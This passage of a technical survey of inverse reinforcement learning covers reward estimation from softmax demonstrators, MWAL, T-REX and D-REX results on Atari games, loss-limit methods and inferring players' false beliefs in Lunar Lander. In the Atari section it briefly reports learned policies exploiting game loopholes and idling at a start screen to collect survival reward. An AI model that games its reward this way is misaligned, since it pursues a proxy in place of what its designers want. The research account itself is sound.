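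Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how the error shrinks as the log gets longer when the demonstrator chooses by softmax. Many reward functions fit such a demonstrator equally well, so Belomestny and colleagues pick the one whose square has the smallest average over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The observer fits a classifier to the demonstrator's choices, then uses least squares to turn the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities into this reward function.

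If the transition law is known, the second step barely amplifies the errors of the first, so accuracy depends mainly on the classifier. When action values depend smoothly on $d$ state variables, the squared error falls roughly as $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $\beta$ now measures smoothness. With $\beta=2$, halving the error takes about six times as much data for one state variable and about 1,400 times as much for 17, the number the half-cheetah has. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a substantially better rate in the worst case.

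If the transition law is unknown, the observer approximates it with a limited number of simple functions and uses a second, independent log from the demonstrator. This adds errors from the approximation, from using the estimated policy in place of the true one, and from solving the equations step by step. One term in the error bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million for $\gamma=0.99$. The analysis shows that the method works in principle, but the bound is too loose to be used to estimate how much data a real application would need. The analysis also covers only finite sets of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to the walking robots, whose actions are continuous.

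Picking the reward function with the smallest average square is only a convention, so the estimate may be misleading in another environment, as with the railway timetable.

### Using the estimate with a different model

Even if the environment stays the same, the observer's model of it may change with more data. Suppose the hopping robot's demonstrator now chooses by softmax with $\beta=1$. The true penalty for crouching is 0.2, and leaning leads to a hop with probability 0.7. Crouching is worth 0.8 and leaning 0.7, so the demonstrator crouches 52.5% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.753.

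The observer knows the value of a hop and that leaning carries no penalty, but its model wrongly assumes that leaning works only half the time. From the log, the observer learns that crouching is worth 0.1 more than leaning. Leaning is worth 0.5 in the model, so crouching must be worth 0.6, and the observer infers a penalty of 0.4 for crouching. That penalty is wrong, but it cancels the model's error about leaning when the two actions are compared. The best plan in the model is therefore to crouch every time, which earns 0.8 in the true environment, more than the demonstrator earns.

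Later, the observer gets more data and corrects the probability to 0.7 but keeps the old reward function. Crouching still looks worth 0.6 and leaning now looks worth 0.7, so the new plan is always to lean. That plan earns 0.7, less than the demonstrator earns. The more accurate model has made the policy worse because the reward function still reflects the old model's error.

The formula for rewards that fit a softmax demonstrator shows how large this error is in general. If the observer uses $\hat P$ in place of the true law $P$, and $v$ is the value function, the estimated reward is off by

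$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right]v(s')$$

In the example, this is $(0.7-0.5)\times 1=0.2$ in favour of leaning, which outweighs crouching's true advantage of 0.1. The observer should therefore re-estimate the reward function whenever the model changes.

Two experiments tested whether estimated rewards still work after a change of this kind. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward function with the medium-expert data and used it to label the medium-replay transitions. They then used the labelled data and a new simulator to train a new policy. It did about as well as one produced by running the whole method on the medium-replay data. This is encouraging, but the first simulator was built with plenty of data from the states the demonstrator visits, so its errors there were probably small. Going from a poor simulator to a good one, as in the hopping example, would be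 a harder test.

Yue and colleagues used a reward function learned with CLARE's simulator to train a policy in the real MuJoCo simulator, which defines how the robots actually move. The policy learned well and performed more stably than one trained on the true rewards. They attribute the stability to the built-in caution, which discourages risky actions. Neither experiment changed the robot itself, so they don't show whether the learned rewards would still work if, say, a leg were heavier.

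Zhao and colleagues offer a more general safeguard, which is to subtract a penalty from the estimated reward of each state and action that is at least as large as the possible error. The estimate $\hat r$ is then never higher than the true reward $r$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for $\hat r$ and $\pi^{*}$ the best policy for $r$, and suppose the two reward functions give $\pi^{*}$ values that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

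$$V^{\hat\pi}(r)\;\ge\;V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^{*}}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^{*}}(r)-\varepsilon$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. Planning with the estimate therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$. The estimate has to be close to $r$ only where the best policy goes, as long as it doesn't exceed $r$ elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues extend their guarantees to a different target environment if it is similar enough to the original.

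In the hopping example, a penalty of 0.2 on leaning would cancel the error, and the robot would crouch. But suppose leaning really worked 90% of the time, and the observer had estimated this correctly from a few records. Leaning would then be better, worth 0.9 against 0.8 for crouching. The same penalty would lower its apparent value to 0.7, so the robot would crouch and miss the improvement.

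## Atari games and language models: learning from demonstrators known to be flawed

The demonstrators in the walking-robot tests were so good that no method had much room to beat them. A flawed demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but its behaviour alone doesn't reveal which parts are mistakes. The observer therefore needs extra information about quality, such as which features of an outcome are good, which demonstrations are better than others, or an upper bound on each demonstrator's loss.

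### Knowing which features are good

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) presented MWAL, the algorithm that stayed close to its demonstrators in the maze experiments. In MWAL, the reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The observer knows that more of any feature is never worse, but not how much each feature matters.

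Let $\mu(\psi)$ be the discounted feature totals of a policy $\psi$, and $\mu_E$ those of the demonstrator. MWAL looks for the policy that solves

$$v^{*}=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\; w\cdot\left[\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\right]$$

This is a game between a learner, who picks the policy, and an imaginary opponent, who picks the weights that make that policy look worst against the demonstrator. Suppose a driver's totals are 5 for speed and 5 for safety. A fast policy has totals of 8 and 4, and a careful one has 4 and 8. The fast policy is worse than the driver if only safety matters, and the careful one is worse if only speed matters. But a learner who tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them averages 6 and 6, which beats the driver by $v^{*}=1$ whatever the weights are.

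The value $v^{*}$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. With enough demonstrations and rounds of training, MWAL's policy satisfies, with high probability,

$$V(\psi)\ge V(\pi_E)+v^{*}-\varepsilon$$

In each round, MWAL solves for the best policy under the current weights, then lowers the weights of the features on which that policy did well. The final policy is to pick one of the policies from these rounds at random and follow it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

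MWAL is guaranteed to improve on the demonstrator only if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. That is impossible if there is one feature per state, because the total discounted number of visits is the same for every policy. This may be why MWAL only matched its demonstrators in the mazes. An observer who is unsure whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative, but Syed and Schapire point out that $v^{*}$ is then zero and the algorithm just mimics the demonstrator.

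They tested MWAL in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. MWAL's policy was just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. MWAL's policy drove at medium speed without doing either. Both policies were better ways to drive, but not by the demonstrators' own standards, since the first was programmed not to care about collisions and the second to seek them. MWAL got the same results with no demonstrator as with the second demonstrator, so the improvement came from the observer's knowledge of the features.

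Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for an unknown transition law. It estimates the law for the states and actions that the demonstrator visits often, and treats everything else as leading to a dead end. Any improvement must therefore come from combining actions the demonstrator has often taken.

### Ranking the demonstrations

With raw images from a video game, nobody can list the good features in advance. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use a ranking of the demonstrations instead. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network $r_\theta$ to give better demonstrations a higher total reward. If $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the estimated rewards along trajectory $\tau$, the model assumes that

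$$P(\tau_j\text{ ranks above }\tau_i)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

and training makes the given ranking as probable as possible. This is softmax choice again, but it describes the person who ranks the demonstrations rather than the demonstrator. The demonstrator can make any kind of mistake, as long as the ranking is mostly right.

Suppose a player breaks 2, 4 and 6 bricks in three games, and an observer ranks the games from worst to best in that order. With a reward of $\theta$ per brick, the observer prefers the third game to the second with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\theta})$, or 88% for $\theta=1$. Any positive $\theta$ favours the correct order, and the best policy under that reward is to break every brick. A method that matches average feature totals would produce a policy that breaks 4 bricks on average.

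The ranking can't show why one game was better than another, though. If the three games also lasted 100, 200 and 300 steps, a reward for every step survived would explain the ranking equally well.

Fitting the reward function requires neither the demonstrator's actions nor the transition law. T-REX compares short pieces of trajectories, so a dozen demonstrations provide thousands of training pairs. It then trains a policy on the estimated rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, which took 50 million frames of further play for an Atari game.

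### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy several times with different amounts of noise, replacing some of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy first.
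4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

The idea is that features which become rarer as noise increases are probably what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. This only works if noise makes the copy worse. In a simplified analysis with many possible actions, the copy picks the best one with probability $\beta$ in every state. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of its actions is replaced by random ones, the copy makes a mistake with probability $1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$. For $\beta=0.6$, that is 40% without noise, 70% with half the actions random and 100% with all of them random. In tests on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

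The analysis assumes that mistakes are equally likely everywhere, but a person with a false belief makes the same mistake every time. The tenant who holds the valve theory always turns the dial to 28° on coming home and overheats the room. D-REX would rank evenings with random settings below the 28° evenings, even though random settings would often overheat the room less. It could therefore infer that the tenant likes hot rooms.

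### Scores on Atari games and walking robots

In both studies, the demonstrators were partly trained game-playing programs. The experimenters ranked the T-REX demonstrations by their true scores but hid the on-screen score from the reward network. The table compares the learned policies with the best single demonstration. The last column comes from a D-REX control experiment, in which a program trained without demonstrations and earned one point for every step it survived.

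| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward for survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
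| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. They were the first methods to do this by a wide margin on such complex tasks without constant human feedback or access to the true rewards.

The survival column makes the result less impressive. In three of the seven D-REX games, a program rewarded only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration. Against the weaker T-REX demonstrations, it would have won in five. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, rewarding survival alone was useless and the learned rewards clearly helped.

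High scores didn't always come from correctly inferring the game's goal. In Q\*bert, the reward function learned by T-REX predicted true scores poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to score points that appeared in none of the demonstrations. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. In Pong, the reward function learned by T-REX favoured long games with no clear winner.

In addition to the demonstrations, the experimenters gave D-REX four recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked last. Without these, the learned reward function often gave a small positive reward just for staying alive, and the program sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. Both studies also trained three policies for each game and reported the one with the best true score. An observer of a real person couldn't choose a policy this way, because they wouldn't know the true scores.

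On the simulated robots, T-REX beat the best demonstration at every skill level tested for the half-cheetah and the hopper, but fell short of it at one level for the four-legged ant. D-REX scored 973 on the half-cheetah, where the demonstration scored 188, and 2,072 on the hopper, where the best demonstration scored 1,168. GAIL scored higher still on the hopper, at 2,700, although it is designed only to match the demonstrator. Outscoring the demonstrator therefore does not prove that a method has inferred the demonstrator's preferences.

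T-REX can cope with an imperfect ranking. On the hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When paid workers ranked videos of the Atari demonstrations, they agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. Ranking the robot demonstrations by when the program had produced them during its training gave mostly comparable results. Given a correct ranking, T-REX also learned from novice human players in five games and beat the best of them in three.

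### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrations. It applies to any estimated reward function $\hat R$ that is a weighted sum of features, if the sizes of the weights add up to at most one:

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{dem}}\;>\;\left\lVert\Phi^{*}-\hat\Phi\right\rVert_\infty+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_s\left|R^{*}(s)-\hat R(s)\right|$$

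The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy under the true reward function $R^{*}$. On the right, $\Phi^{*}$ and $\hat\Phi$ are the discounted feature totals of the best policy and the learned one, and the first term is the largest difference between them on any single feature. The second term is the largest error in the estimated reward of any state, multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$. The sum of the two terms is an upper bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, so the condition requires this bound to be smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall.

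With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100. If the demonstrator loses 30 and the feature totals differ by at most 10, the estimated rewards have to be within 0.1 of the truth in every state. That margin shrinks to 0.01 if the demonstrator loses only 12.

The condition fails when the demonstrator is already nearly optimal, when the estimated reward is badly wrong in even one state, or when reinforcement learning finds a policy that behaves very differently from the best one. The learned policy may still beat the demonstrator in any of these cases. For example, adding 1 to every reward counts as a large error but may not change which policy is best. An observer can't check the condition, because every term depends on the true reward function or the best policy.

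Brown and colleagues argue that rankings help because knowing the full ranking of all policies never leaves more reward functions feasible than knowing only the best policy, and usually leaves fewer. If each randomly chosen comparison rules out half of the remaining false reward functions, seven are enough to rule out 99% of them. D-REX will probably need more, because comparisons between noisy copies of one policy rule out many of the same reward functions.

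### Declared limits on each demonstrator's loss

A ranking is no help when demonstrators are about equally good but at different things. For this case, Kim and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that the observer declare a limit $\epsilon_k$ on the loss of each demonstrator $k$, measured in average reward per step. A reward function $r$ is feasible if no policy beats any demonstrator by more than that demonstrator's limit:

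$$\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\left[d^{\pi}(s,a)-d_k(s,a)\right]\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and demonstrator }k$$

where $d^{\pi}$ and $d_k$ are occupancies. Each condition is linear in $r$. There are far too many policies to list, but the observer can replace them with one unknown value $v(s)$ per state, which must satisfy

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\epsilon_k$$

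The first condition makes $v$ at least as high as the value of the best policy, and the second keeps each demonstrator within its limit. A standard linear-programming solver can then search for $r$ and $v$ together. This requires the transition law or, in the version for neural networks, enough recorded transitions to check the first condition on the data, but no noise model.

A small example is a quiz with three kinds of question that come up equally often. Each question has two answers, one right and one wrong. A right answer is worth ⅓ and a wrong one 0, so a perfect player averages 0.333 per question. Three demonstrators each get a different kind of question wrong every time and the other two right. Each averages 0.222, a loss of 0.111 compared with perfect play, and the observer correctly declares this as the limit on each demonstrator's loss.

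With only the first demonstrator's log, the observer can't rule out a reward function that gives this demonstrator's wrong answer a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Under that reward function, the first demonstrator would lose nothing, and a player who gave all the right answers would lose 0.333. The second demonstrator correctly answers the kind of question the first gets wrong, so it would also lose 0.333, which is three times its limit. With both logs, the observer can therefore rule out this reward function.

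Kim and colleagues measure progress by the gap, which is the most that the truly best policy could lose under any reward function still in the set. Here the gap falls from 0.333 with one demonstrator to 0.222 with two and 0.167 with three.

A new demonstrator narrows the set exactly when its limit is below the largest loss it could have under any reward function still in the set. The second demonstrator's largest possible loss was 0.333, so a limit of 0.111 narrowed the set. A second copy of the first demonstrator would add nothing. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. If the new demonstrator spends a fraction $\alpha$ of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and the earlier demonstrators visited $n$ pairs, any limit below $\alpha/n$ narrows the set.

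### Two bounds on the gap

The first bound is useful when the demonstrators, taken together, behave almost like the best policy. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, the gap is at most the total difference between the average's occupancy and the best policy's, plus the average of their limits. In the quiz this comes to 0.78, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 0.333.

The second bound can hold even if every demonstrator is poor. It guarantees a gap of at most $\delta$ if some demonstrator exposes every reward function $\tilde r$ under which the best policy would lose more than $\delta$. To do so, the demonstrator must already be within $\delta$ of its limit under some reference function $r'$ that makes the best policy optimal. Moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must also widen the best policy's lead over that demonstrator. The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ is then the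 sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{loss of the best policy under }\tilde r}_{>\,\delta}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{change in its lead over the demonstrator}}_{>\,0}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{loss of the demonstrator under }r'}_{\ge\,\epsilon_k-\delta}$$

The total is more than $\epsilon_k$, so the demonstrator's limit rules out $\tilde r$. A finite number of demonstrators can cover all such reward functions, at least for a slightly stricter version of the condition.

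### Choosing one reward function

The gap in the quiz stops at 0.167 because limits on the demonstrators' losses can't rule out reward functions under which the answers differ little in value. Under the worst remaining reward function, each wrong answer is worth 0.25 and each right one 0.083, and all three demonstrators would lose exactly 0.111. A reward function that values all six answers equally is also always feasible.

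Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward function under which the average demonstrator outperforms, by the widest margin, a baseline policy that the observer knows to be much worse. If the baseline answers the quiz at random, this method recovers the true rewards exactly.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose each demonstrator instead gets only one kind of question right, and the observer correctly raises the limits to 0.222. For every kind of question, most demonstrators now give the wrong answer. The method gives all the reward to wrong answers if the baseline answers randomly, but recovers the true rewards if the baseline always answers wrongly. The second baseline in effect supplies the information about which answers are wrong.

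Kim and colleagues describe their second bound as requiring only sufficient coverage, but its condition fails in this version of the quiz even though the demonstrators together show every right answer. The reward function that favours the wrong answers makes the demonstrators look better, so none of them shows that it is wrong.

Two other conditions can narrow the choice of reward function. If the observer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some amount, this adds a linear condition that rules out the reward function that values everything equally. The observer can also require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action by some margin. This removes many uninformative reward functions, but it discourages any improvement that no demonstrator has shown.

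### When the declared limits are wrong

All of this depends on the limits. If the observer in the first version of the quiz mistakenly declares that the third demonstrator never errs, the method rates both answers equally good on the kind of question where that demonstrator is weak. The other two demonstrators get that kind right, but that doesn't fix the mistake, and the observer gets no warning because the set is never empty. Limits that are too loose rule out nothing. With limits of 0.333, for example, the method could put all the reward on one kind of question.

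Declaring a correct limit is also difficult. The observer has to know how often a demonstrator errs and how much reward each error loses, on a scale where all the rewards add up to one. The size of that loss is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while monitoring validation performance. As with the threshold in CLARE, this only works if the observer has another way to measure what the demonstrator wants.

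### Data that mislead the other methods

Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which two rival approaches remain wrong, no matter how small the first bound on the gap becomes. The first rival is maximum-entropy estimation with a separate softmax parameter $\beta$ for each declared limit. Its dataset has one state with two actions, where one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and many bad ones always take the worse one.

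The estimator adds up the evidence from all demonstrators, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. With $\beta=10$ for the good demonstrator and $\beta=1$ for the others, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by at least 0.5. In Kim and colleagues' method, extra copies of a demonstrator don't change which reward functions are feasible. They affect which one the method picks, because they count towards the average demonstrator, but the good demonstrator's low limit keeps the resulting error small.

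The error comes partly from the choice of $\beta$. The bad demonstrators' declared limit of 1 is too loose to give any information about them, but $\beta=1$ means that they usually choose the better action. An observer who set $\beta$ to zero for them would ignore their choices and avoid the error.

The second rival fits a reward function to rankings, as T-REX does. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two middling ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one takes the third. The estimator is given three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour the second action, and the rewards must sum to one, so the estimator gives that action all the reward.

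This example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. A complete ranking would include them, and adding them moves all the reward to the best action. The example therefore shows a problem with incomplete rankings, not with ranking in general.

### A grid with portals and a language model

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the way to a goal. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how much the truly best policy would lose under the estimated reward function, so a smaller loss is better.

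| Demonstrators | Number | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows a different single portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, none of the demonstrators was good, but together they covered every portal, and the method learned nearly everything it needed. Every demonstrator had the same declared limit of 0.1, even the one that knew all 20 portals, so the method needed no information about which demonstrators were better.

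The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by writing a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model to score responses, then tested how often it scored a perfect response above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

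The baseline in this experiment wrote "unknown" for every tool, like the always-wrong baseline in the quiz. This gave the method the information that the demonstrators' most common answer was bad. The maximum-entropy version lacked this information and learned to favour that answer.

Neither experiment trained a new policy and compared it with the demonstrators. The grid measure would also give a perfect score of zero to a reward function that values everything equally. The selection rule avoids that function, but a low score still shows only that the best policy is close to optimal under the estimate. A program trained on the estimate might not find that policy.

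### Adding flawed demonstrators to an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues had earlier studied a similar set of reward functions, but with one demonstrator known to be optimal. Each of the other demonstrators has a known limit $\xi_i$ on its loss, which must hold from every starting state.

An observer facing the same task in the same environment could just copy the optimal demonstrator. Flawed demonstrators are useful because they show how bad the alternatives are. In the earlier train example, the traveller always took route B and the right train, so route A could have been worth 0.99 or −50. Suppose a second traveller has the same preferences, always takes route A, and loses at most 0.3 by doing so. If the right train is worth 1, route A must be worth at least 0.7, which is useful for an app that has to plan around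 engineering works.

The limit is less informative if the flawed demonstrator rarely takes the action. If the second traveller took route A on only 10% of days, and the best route otherwise, a limit of 0.3 would show only that route A is worth at least −2. In general, an action that the optimal demonstrator avoids can be worse than the best one by at most

$$\frac{\xi_i}{d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}$$

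where $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ is how often flawed demonstrator $i$ takes the action in state $s$, and $d_i(s)$ is the discounted number of times it visits that state. The observer can use whichever starting state and demonstrator give the lowest figure. A flawed demonstrator who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds nothing.

Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the smaller set is never easier than estimating the set for the optimal demonstrator alone, and can take much more data. The extra data needed grows as the flawed demonstrators' actions become rarer, because the observer has to estimate how often they take each one. When the flawed demonstrators' limits are small enough, a simple algorithm that samples every state and action equally often needs about as little data as any method can. But it must be able to try any action in any state and ask what each demonstrator would do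 there, which an observer with only a log can't do.

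## A lander game and tennis serves: agents that misjudge their environment

Some agents plan well but perform badly because they are wrong about what their actions do. The tenant who holds the valve theory, for instance, has a plan that would be sensible if the thermostat worked as the tenant believes. An agent's beliefs about the probability of each next state form its subjective transition law.

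### How a false belief looks like a preference

A pilot in a video game can fire a spacecraft's engine early or late. An early burn always lands the craft safely but uses extra fuel. A late burn saves the fuel but lands the craft safely only half the time. The pilot underestimates gravity and believes late burns succeed 95% of the time. A safe landing is worth 1 to the pilot, a crash 0 and the extra fuel 0.2, so the pilot values an early burn at 0.8 and a late one at 0.95. Choosing by softmax with $\beta=10$, the pilot burns late in 82% of landings and earns 0.55 on average.

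Suppose an observer knows everything except the pilot's beliefs and the value of the fuel. The observer can tell from the log that the pilot values a late burn 0.15 more than an early one. If the observer assumes that the pilot knows the real odds, they will infer that a late burn is worth 0.5 to the pilot, so an early one must be worth 0.35 and the fuel 0.65. An autopilot built on these rewards would always burn late and earn 0.5, which is less than the pilot earns and less than the 0.8 it would earn by always burning early.

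If $q$ is the success rate the pilot expects from late burns and $c$ is the value of the fuel, the log determines only their sum:

$$q+c=1.15$$

A pilot with correct beliefs who hates wasting fuel ($q=0.5$, $c=0.65$) behaves exactly like the overconfident pilot ($q=0.95$, $c=0.2$).

The observer needs two transition laws: the pilot's to interpret the pilot's choices, and the real one to plan. If the observer uses the real law for both, it infers the wrong value for the fuel. If it uses the pilot's law for both, it infers the right value but repeats the pilot's mistake, because late burns still look better under that law.

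Rational expectations, the economists' assumption that beliefs match the real probabilities, sets $q$ to 0.5. The assumption is convenient because it lets the observer estimate the agent's beliefs by counting transitions, as Rust did with odometer readings. It is plausible for a maintenance superintendent with years of experience, but less so for somebody playing a game for the first time.

### Inferring what players believe about a lander

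In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate people's beliefs by watching them perform tasks whose rewards the observer knows. For example, if the rules of the game set the fuel penalty at 0.2, the pilot's choices imply $q=0.95$. The observer can then use this belief to interpret the same pilot's behaviour in tasks with unknown rewards.

The observer can't estimate the beliefs by fitting a model to the recorded transitions, because these show what happened and not what the user expected. The method therefore works backwards from the choices. It gives each training task $i$ its own action values $Q_i$, while all tasks share one subjective transition law $T$. It then minimises

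$$\sum_i\left[-\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\ln\pi_i(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2\right]$$

$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

Here $D_i$ is the log for task $i$, $R_i$ is its known reward function, $\pi_i$ is the softmax policy for $Q_i$, and $V_i(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_i(s,a)}$. The first term fits the action values to the user's choices. The second, weighted by $\rho$, makes them consistent with the known rewards and the user's beliefs.

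One task isn't enough to identify the user's beliefs, because a user who believed that every action leads straight to the target could have produced any log. Tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, since the same beliefs have to explain the behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs by assuming that the user expects each action to do what some available action really does, as if the buttons had the wrong labels.

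Once the observer has estimated the beliefs, an assistant can correct the user's controls. When the user chooses action $a^h$, the assistant carries out

$$\arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(T(\cdot\mid s,a^h)\,\middle\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is relative entropy. This is the action whose real effect is closest to what the user expected. If the user presses a button to go left but that button really moves the craft down, the assistant presses the one that moves it left. The assistant doesn't need to know the user's goal, because the user still does the planning. It does need the real transition law, and it can't correct a plan that would be bad even if the user's beliefs were true.

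Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. In one test, users moved around a 7-by-7 grid but had mixed up the four movement buttons. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. Assuming that users had mislabelled the buttons helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but had varying effects when it differed between cells. In another test, a user had to steer an object with inertia but believed that the arrow keys set its speed directly. The algorithm recovered this belief. The user swung back and forth around the target or left the area without assistance, but usually went straight to the target with it.

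Another experiment on the grid tested whether the observer could learn a confused user's reward function. A maximum-entropy method failed when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but learned accurate rewards when it used the estimated beliefs to interpret the user's choices.

### The lander game with human players

In the human test, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Reddy and colleagues varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. The nine possible landing sites provided nine training tasks with known rewards. The researchers represented the players' beliefs as a weighted mix of 100 random settings of the game's physics.

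According to the estimates, players believed the game ran more slowly and had weaker forces than it really did. This fits how they often crashed, as if they had underestimated gravity. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often ($p<0.0001$ for both). They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

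| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The players therefore did better at the goal they were given, although their ratings suggest that they still crashed fairly often. The improvement is weaker evidence that they held false beliefs. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier for anyone to land. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might produce a similar log, from which the method would wrongly infer a belief that the game was slow. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler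 version to save effort. Comparing these results with those of an assistant that only slowed the craft would help to separate the explanations.

### Estimating rewards and the transition law together

An observer can also misread a demonstrator who understands the environment better than the observer does. *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Herman, 2020) gives the example of a household robot learning to carry things to a couch. Its owner demonstrates a route around a carpet, knowing that the carpet would slow the robot down. The robot has no data about carpets. If it assumes it can move equally fast everywhere, it will infer that the owner likes routes close to the walls or windows.

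The detour could instead have taught the robot something about the carpet. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use this idea to learn about transitions that never appear in the log. They look for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_t\left[\ln\pi_{\theta_R,\theta_A}(a_t\mid s_t)+\ln P_{\theta_T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

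where $\theta_R$ describes the rewards, $\theta_A$ the transition law the agent believes in, and $\theta_T$ the real one. The algorithm starts with a transition law estimated from the recorded moves. In each round, it solves the agent's decision problem, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the log, and adjusts all the parameters together.

The test was a navigation task on a satellite image divided into grid cells. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in the forest, so the simulated expert had to choose between risky short cuts and longer, safer routes. The reward depended on only two features, the brightness of the cell and whether it was the goal. Because the reward is so simple, the expert's choices are informative about the transition law. If no weighting of the two features can explain why the expert avoids the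 forest, the forest must be hard to cross.

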